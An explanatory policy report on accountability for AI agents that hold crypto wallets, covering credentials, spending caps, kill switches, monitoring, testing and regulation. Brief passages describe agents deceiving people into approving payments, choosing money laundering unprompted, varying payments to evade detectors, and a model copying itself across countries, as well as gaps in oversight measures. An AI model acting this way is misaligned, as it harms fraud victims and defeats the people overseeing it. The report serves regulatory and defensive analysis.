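A court judgment does not by itself move bitcoin. In November 2020 the US government filed a forfeiture case against about 69,370 bitcoin, then worth more than $1 billion, which a hacker had taken years earlier from Silk Road, an online drug market. The coins had been at a publicly visible address since 2013. The government took custody of them only after it identified the hacker, whom court papers call "Individual X", and the hacker signed an agreement to give them up. A judge could have awarded the bitcoin to the government years earlier,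 but the network would not have transferred it without a valid signature.

Authorities can take control of stablecoins without the holder's private key if the issuer cooperates. In June 2025, prosecutors in Washington filed a forfeiture case against about $225 million in USDT that they linked to investment scams. Tether, which issues USDT, had already frozen tokens connected with the investigation, and it could reissue the tokens to the government without the scammers' keys.

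If the key to an agent's bitcoin is in sealed hardware, police who seize the machine may still be unable to move the bitcoin. They would have to get the program to sign a transaction, find a flaw in the hardware or locate someone with a backup of the key.

### Making the agent a legal person

A more radical solution is to give the agent legal personality, as the law already does for companies. The agent could then own its wallet, buy insurance and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament said there was no need for it. Allen and colleagues mention similar proposals for blockchain systems, along with arbitration that a program could enforce.

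The main objection to giving an agent its own legal personality is that this might shield the people behind it from liability. Suppose an agent has $500 and causes a loss of $50,000. The victim can recover only 1% from the agent, and the developer who took out earlier profits may owe nothing. A law could require insurance or a minimum balance, but someone would have to check that the agent has it. Punishment is also a problem, because an agent can't go to prison and a fine deters it only if losing money conflicts with its goals.

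An existing type of company might already achieve something similar. In 2014 the US law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a limited liability company (LLC) with no members:

1. A person sets up an LLC.
2. Its operating agreement says that the company will do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers the program and its money to the company.
4. The person resigns, leaving the company without members.

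An LLC is a legal person, so a program that controls one can in effect own property and sign contracts through it. Under the model LLC law that many states have adopted, an LLC normally has to wind up after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. Critics reply that legislators never meant to allow companies without people, and a court could well agree with them.

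Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted in 2018 that such companies were possible but thought they would be dangerous, because criminals could use them and punishment does little to deter software. LoPucki doubted that states would stop them, because states compete for the fees that companies pay. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, but these would probably not prevent such companies, because the legal person is the company rather than the AI.

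A memberless company would at least have to name a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for it, so a victim would know where to send a claim. A blockchain address provides no such contact. But the registered agent might not know who founded the company, and since March 2025 FinCEN has not required US companies to report their real owners.

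## Proposals for tying agent wallets to accountable people

Some proposals would require a person or company to vouch for an AI agent's wallet and act as its contact, as a registered agent does for a company. Others would leave the owner unnamed but limit what the wallet can spend, or require businesses that deal with it to carry out checks.

### "Know your agent" credentials

Banks have know-your-customer checks, and Gong lists "Know Your Agent" among the governance measures that finance between agents will need. There is no single agreed design. A typical one would use a credential, a signed digital file stating that a verified principal stands behind a particular wallet:

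1. The principal proves their identity to an issuer, such as a bank or an exchange.
2. The agent's wallet signs a message to show that it has the private key for its address.
3. The issuer signs a credential containing the address, the agent's spending limits, an expiry date and the number of the principal's file.
4. When the agent wants to buy something, it shows the credential and signs a random number chosen by the seller. A thief who had copied only the credential could not do this.
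5. The seller checks the signatures, the limits and the issuer's list of cancelled credentials.

This credential leads to a file that names a person, whereas an entry in the ERC-8004 registry leads only to a blockchain address. A seller who loses money can give the file number to the police, who can ask the issuer for the name. An agent without an owner could get a credential only if somebody agreed to take responsibility for it.

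Credentials could also cover agents that hire other agents. An agent allowed to spend $500 could sign a credential allowing the agent it hires to spend $100, and a seller would check both credentials. Gong points out that an agent may depend on a model company, a wallet firm and other agents, so someone must be able to check that every important step stayed within the principal's instructions.

The main weakness is that the issuer cannot tell who uses the key afterwards. A fraudster could pay someone $100 to register a wallet and hand over the key, just as criminals pay people to open bank accounts, though the police could still question the person who registered it. Issuers may also be careless, especially if they earn a fee for each credential. A seller who downloads the list of cancelled credentials once a day could accept a cancelled one for up to 24 hours.

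Agents may need several credentials at first. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), commissioned by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that payment companies and suppliers of corporate login systems are developing separate standards that do not work together. A principal who cancels an agent's authority on one platform may therefore leave it active on another.

### Proving that a responsible person exists without naming them

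If an agent shows every seller the same file number, the sellers can compare records and track its principal's spending. A zero-knowledge proof, which Tornado Cash uses to hide which deposit a user is withdrawing, can prevent this.

The simplest version proves that someone who has published S = s × G knows the secret number s. G is the kind of shared point that wallets use to make public keys.

1. The principal's software picks a random number r and sends the seller R = r × G.
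2. The seller replies with a random number c.
3. The software sends back z = r + c × s.
4. The seller checks that z × G = R + c × S.

Suppose s = 7, r = 5 and c = 3, so z = 26. The seller knows that r + 3s = 26, but r = 2 and s = 8 would fit too. With numbers as large as real keys, the seller has no practical way to find the right pair. Someone who doesn't know s has almost no chance of answering correctly if they couldn't predict c.

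A credential system would use more complex proofs of this kind. The software would prove that an approved issuer had signed its secret, S, and that the credential was still valid, without revealing S or the signature. If the issuer had verified 5,000 principals, the seller would learn only that one of them was responsible.

Someone still has to be able to find the accountable person after a fraud. The agent could attach the file number in encrypted form and prove that it matches the credential. Only a designated body could decrypt it, and only under a court order. Two institutions could each hold half of the decryption key, so that neither could look up names alone.

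In written testimony to Congress, *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System*, Circle's president Tarbert (2026) calls the general idea "conditional confidentiality". Records stay hidden from the public, but auditors, regulators and police can see them when the law allows. Tarbert argues that society doesn't have to choose between making every record public and making secrecy absolute. That is right, but some of the trade-off remains, because a body that can decrypt names for a court can also decrypt them for a government that ignores the courts, or lose its key to a hacker.

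Parts of these proposals are close to ordinary use. EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These should let people prove one fact, such as their age, without revealing other personal details. The wallets are meant for people, but an issuer could use one to verify an agent's principal.

### Spending limits, delays and human approval

Wallets can already enforce caps through session keys or a wallet firm's settings. Regulators could require wallet firms to turn on these caps for every agent.

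The most an agent can lose is roughly its daily cap multiplied by the number of days until somebody notices. With a cap of $200 and a principal who checks every three days, that is $600. Holding payments above $100 for 24 hours and alerting the principal would allow time to cancel them. Delaying every payment would make x402 useless, since a seller expects to deliver a one-cent forecast within seconds.

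Marino and Juels want researchers to explore several limits designed for agents:

- **Human signatures.** Stablecoin companies could ask for evidence that a person approved an unusual payment, such as a fingerprint or face scan on a phone. Marino and Juels warn that agents might learn to deceive people into approving without thinking. They would also allow a "more-trusted" agent to sign instead, which might catch mistakes but would not add an accountable person.
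- **Reversible payments.** A token could hold each payment for a few days while arbitrators hear complaints. This might have rescued Lobstar Wilde's tokens, but sellers would have to wait for their money, and dishonest buyers could demand refunds for goods they had received.
- **Kill switches.** A contract that an agent launched could include a way for someone to stop it. Whoever has the switch might then count as a controller under FATF's test. That would help the authorities, but it would also give developers a reason to leave the switch out.

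These limits mostly protect honest principals from their own agents. A principal who wants an agent to launder money can use wallet software without limits, or run 100 agents that each move $200 a day.

### Duties on wallet firms, websites and stablecoin issuers

Legislators could make a wallet firm's duties depend on whether it can refuse to sign, not on whether it can move money by itself. A firm that can refuse would then have to identify the agent's principal and screen the agent's payments, even if the firm did not count as a custodian. Customers could still avoid the rule by putting a private key on their own server. Many probably wouldn't bother, so the rule would reach ordinary users and careless criminals more than determined ones.

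Checks on DeFi websites would do much less, because an agent can send its transaction straight to the smart contract, so the contract itself would have to check for a credential. In August 2025 the US Treasury asked for public comments on digital identity tools, and mentioned that DeFi contracts might use them to check for a credential before carrying out a transaction. Developers can't add such a check to a contract whose code can no longer be changed, and if a contract does have the check, anyone can launch a copy that leaves it out.

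Stablecoin issuers are in the strongest position to require credentials because everyone who uses a coin depends on its contract. An issuer could accept only wallets with credentials, as the planned Swiss franc coin would. The burden would be heavy, since every holder would need a credential, including people who have never used an AI agent.

A milder version would exempt small payments. Jiang proposes a digital identity system in which users control their own data, small transfers can stay anonymous or pseudonymous, and larger ones require more verification. An issuer could stop agents from splitting payments to stay under the threshold by giving each verified person ten one-time codes a month, each good for $100 of anonymous transfers. The coin's contract would record used codes without identifying their holders. A criminal moving $50,000 this way in one month would need codes from 50 people,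 each a possible witness.

Agents could respond by switching to ether or to a stablecoin with no checks. US law will make the second option a little harder. According to Tarbert, from July 2028 crypto businesses will not be allowed to sell in the US any stablecoins from unlicensed issuers. An agent might still get such coins from another agent.

### Identity checks by sellers of computing and AI models

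If the companies that sell computing power and access to AI models verified their customers, police could get the name of the customer behind even an agent that never exchanges its crypto for ordinary money.

Some checks of this kind exist or have been proposed. OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity before using some of its more advanced models through its API. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

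A rule aimed at large training runs would miss most agents. The Qwen model that copied itself from country to country needs only one graphics processor. Checking the identity of everyone who rents one would also cover students and small businesses. Hosting companies would then have to store many more identity documents that hackers could steal. A narrower rule might apply only to customers who pay from a wallet without a credential.

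An agent also needs only one host that doesn't check who its customers are. Suppose there are 20 hosts and each has a 90% chance of refusing an unidentified customer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Model companies have even less control, because agents can run models that are free to download. An agent that breaks into other people's computers avoids checks by both hosts and model companies.

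### Monitoring wallets for signs of an agent

Marino and Juels also suggest that exchanges and wallet firms monitor accounts known to belong to agents and look for patterns that reveal agents behind other accounts. If this worked, it would help with their worry that nobody can measure how much harm agents do.

False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose that 1% of a million wallets belong to agents, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. It would flag 9,000 agents and 19,800 other wallets, so fewer than a third of its alerts would be correct. Even a correct alert shows only that software is using the wallet, which is legal. Ordinary scripts would look much the same to the detector. An agent could also vary the timing and size of its payments to avoid detection.

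A detector's flag is therefore a poor reason to block a payment, but it could help an exchange decide which customers to question. Monitoring known agents is more promising because each agent's credential would list its limits. If an agent approved for one-cent data purchases tried to send $5,000 to a mixer, its wallet firm would have a good reason to stop the payment.

### Testing models before release

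Marino and Juels propose that developers test an agent before giving it a wallet, to see how readily it creates scam contracts, hides its payments with mixers or buys things on the dark web. They also propose testing every agent before release for the ability to learn to use crypto without help, since an agent may gain access to a wallet its developer never meant it to have. They call existing benchmarks, which cover hacking smart contracts and falling for blockchain fraud, "promising, if incomplete, starts".

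Testing is the only measure here that could prevent training from leaving an agent with a tendency to launder money. It would help most when the principal is honest and the agent chooses a criminal method by itself. Criminal law also has the most trouble finding a guilty person in those cases.

An agent that passes every test can still fail in use. If it refuses to launder money in all 300 test runs, a developer can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate in those conditions is below 1%. At that rate, 100,000 agents that each face one such opportunity could still produce up to 1,000 failures. Real customers will also create situations that the tests left out, and anyone can retrain a downloadable model to remove its refusals.

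### What authorities had said and done by December 2026

Dubai has a rule that would cover some agents. The emirate's Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority (VARA) makes it binding on licensed crypto firms through its *Technology and Information Rulebook*. The *Algorithm Governance* rule requires a firm to give its board "robust oversight and control" of any algorithms it uses in its crypto business. The firm must also record the algorithms' logic, data and results, and employ competent staff to keep them working properly.

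The rule does not mention AI agents, but an agent that moves customers' coins for a licensed firm would surely count as an algorithm. A customer's own agent in a self-custodied wallet would not be covered. Firms may also struggle to comply, because nobody can write down the logic of a large language model the way they could for a trading formula. VARA's general counsel, Ruben Bombardi, said in an interview in Mathew (2026), *Crypto regulation*, that calling a product "AI-powered" does not replace governance, but his comment did not add a rule.

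The Dubai Financial Services Authority, which regulates the city's international financial centre, has published *Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper on the authority delegated to AI agents. The paper states that it is neither guidance nor the regulator's policy.

The Mills Review, published in July, found that the UK has no legal definition of agent identity, no duty to verify agents and no registry of the people who operate them. It recommends that the FCA consider minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers: valid instructions, a link to an identity, and a mandate that firms can verify and customers can withdraw. It favours developing the standards through Open Finance, a project for sharing customers' financial data between firms, but acknowledges that AI may spread faster than this work can be completed.

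The FCA's leaders will decide which of the Mills Review's recommendations to adopt. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the regulator will examine within three to six months which activities its rules cover, and will keep its existing accountability rules for senior managers. The review is about retail finance, so it offers much more to a bank customer who uses an agent than to someone harmed by an agent operating from a self-custodied wallet.

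PYMNTS reports that Representative Bill Foster told a US House hearing on 2 September that a legally traceable person must stand behind any agent operating in finance. In his testimony, Circle's Tarbert described agents acting within limits that humans set, and said human accountability should remain. Circle sells wallets with such limits, so he was partly describing its product. When Representative Bryan Steil asked whether smart contracts for payments between agents needed more work, Tarbert agreed and said the industry was in the "early innings".

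Two bills would go further, although neither is mainly about crypto:

- Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want NIST, the US standards agency, to write standards for identifying agents within a year of their bill becoming law. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but that the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Forkast says the bill also calls for tamper-proof logs and records linking agents to their developers and vendors. Those records might not name the principal whose money an agent spends.
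- Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require agents with access to sensitive accounts to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC vetted registry for AI agent providers* says that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The Federal Trade Commission could remove providers from a registry for breaking the rules, but could not stop platforms from using them.

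FinCEN's main guidance on crypto predates agent wallets. Mills writes that the EU is addressing agents' authority through its AI Act and its revised payment services law, PSD3, but neither law is mainly about self-custodied crypto.

In January 2026, Singapore's government published a voluntary framework that advises organisations to limit what AI agents can do and to keep humans accountable. Its central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial firms in November 2025. Hong Kong's securities regulator told licensed firms in 2024 to keep a human involved when they use language models for high-risk work such as investment advice. All three documents are written for organisations that use AI, so they are unlikely to reach an anonymous person running an agent at home.

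### Objections from privacy advocates and developers

Identity checks are more intrusive on a public ledger than at a bank, because anyone who connects a name with an address can read every payment that address has ever made. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised this problem when FinCEN proposed its rule on self-custodied wallets in 2020. Zero-knowledge credentials solve much of this problem, as long as the issuer keeps its files safe and agents use new addresses.

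Some people also fear that a payment credential will become a general identity card. MeriTalk's *Congress warms to digital IDs as fraud privacy concerns grow* reports that Democrats and Republicans have both resisted giving every citizen a federal identifier. Foster answers that "you actually cannot solve privacy until you solve digital identity". This is plausible for identity theft, because a good credential keeps impostors out, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to make a lawful payment without any institution keeping a record.

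Some people can't easily get a credential. Mills estimates that about 900,000 people in the UK have no bank account, and Tarbert cites 117.8 million forcibly displaced people worldwide, many with little or no access to banks. A rule that required credentials only for AI agents would probably affect few of them, but an agent could avoid it by posing as a person, since their payments look the same on the ledger. Requiring a credential for every wallet would shut refugees and other people without papers out of a system that was open to them.

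Developers worry that they will have to police their users. Jiang cites the crypto advocate Peter Van Valkenburgh, who argues that US anti-money-laundering law sets almost no limit on which businesses the government can treat as financial institutions. Jiang also argues that rules built around trusted intermediaries conflict with crypto's purpose of doing without them. This second argument explains why developers resist the rules, but it does less to show that the rules are wrong, since many users already rely on exchanges and stablecoin issuers.

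Marino and Juels think developers' cooperation will be critical, and to win it they would apply new controls only to agents. This is politically sensible, but it faces the same difficulty of telling agents and people apart.

### Credentials work only if others refuse wallets without them

Criminals have no reason to apply for a credential that can be traced to them. Voluntary schemes therefore bind only people who already intend to follow the rules, unless sellers, exchanges or issuers refuse to deal with anyone without the credential.

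In ordinary finance, firms have their own reasons to ask for credentials. Mills expects a firm that cannot tell who will pay for an agent's mistakes to insist on human confirmation at each step. A shop that accepts cards also risks having to refund a payment if the cardholder disputes it. A seller paid through x402 faces little of this risk because the transfer is final. It may lose customers by asking for credentials and gain almost nothing.

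Governments could change this by making a business share the victim's loss if it accepted a large payment from a wallet without a credential. They could also refuse to buy from companies whose agents lack credentials, as the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would encourage. Neither approach would affect two agents that trade only with each other in a coin whose issuer does not check for credentials.

| Measure | Gap it closes | Remaining hole |
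|---|---|---|
| "Know your agent" credential | A wallet address does not lead to a name | People can rent out their names, and criminals need not apply |
| Credential that hides the name | Sellers could track a principal's spending | Whoever can decrypt names may misuse that power or lose the key |
| Spending caps and delays | An agent can lose everything before anyone notices | A dishonest principal can use a wallet without limits |
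| Human co-signer | No person sees a payment before it happens | People approve without reading |
| Duties on wallet firms | A firm that can refuse a payment may have no duty to check it | Users can keep the key on their own server |
| Checks by DeFi websites | Nobody identifies the user of a decentralised exchange | Agents can go straight to the contract |
| Credentials required by stablecoin issuers | Coins pass between self-custodied wallets unchecked | Agents can use ether or another coin |
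| Checks by sellers of computing and models | An agent that never cashes out avoids exchanges | One lax host, a downloadable model or a hacked computer is enough |
| Monitoring for agents | Nobody knows which wallets agents use | Scripts look similar, and most alerts may be false |
| Testing before release | An honest principal's agent may choose a crime by itself | Tests miss rare failures, and users can retrain open models |
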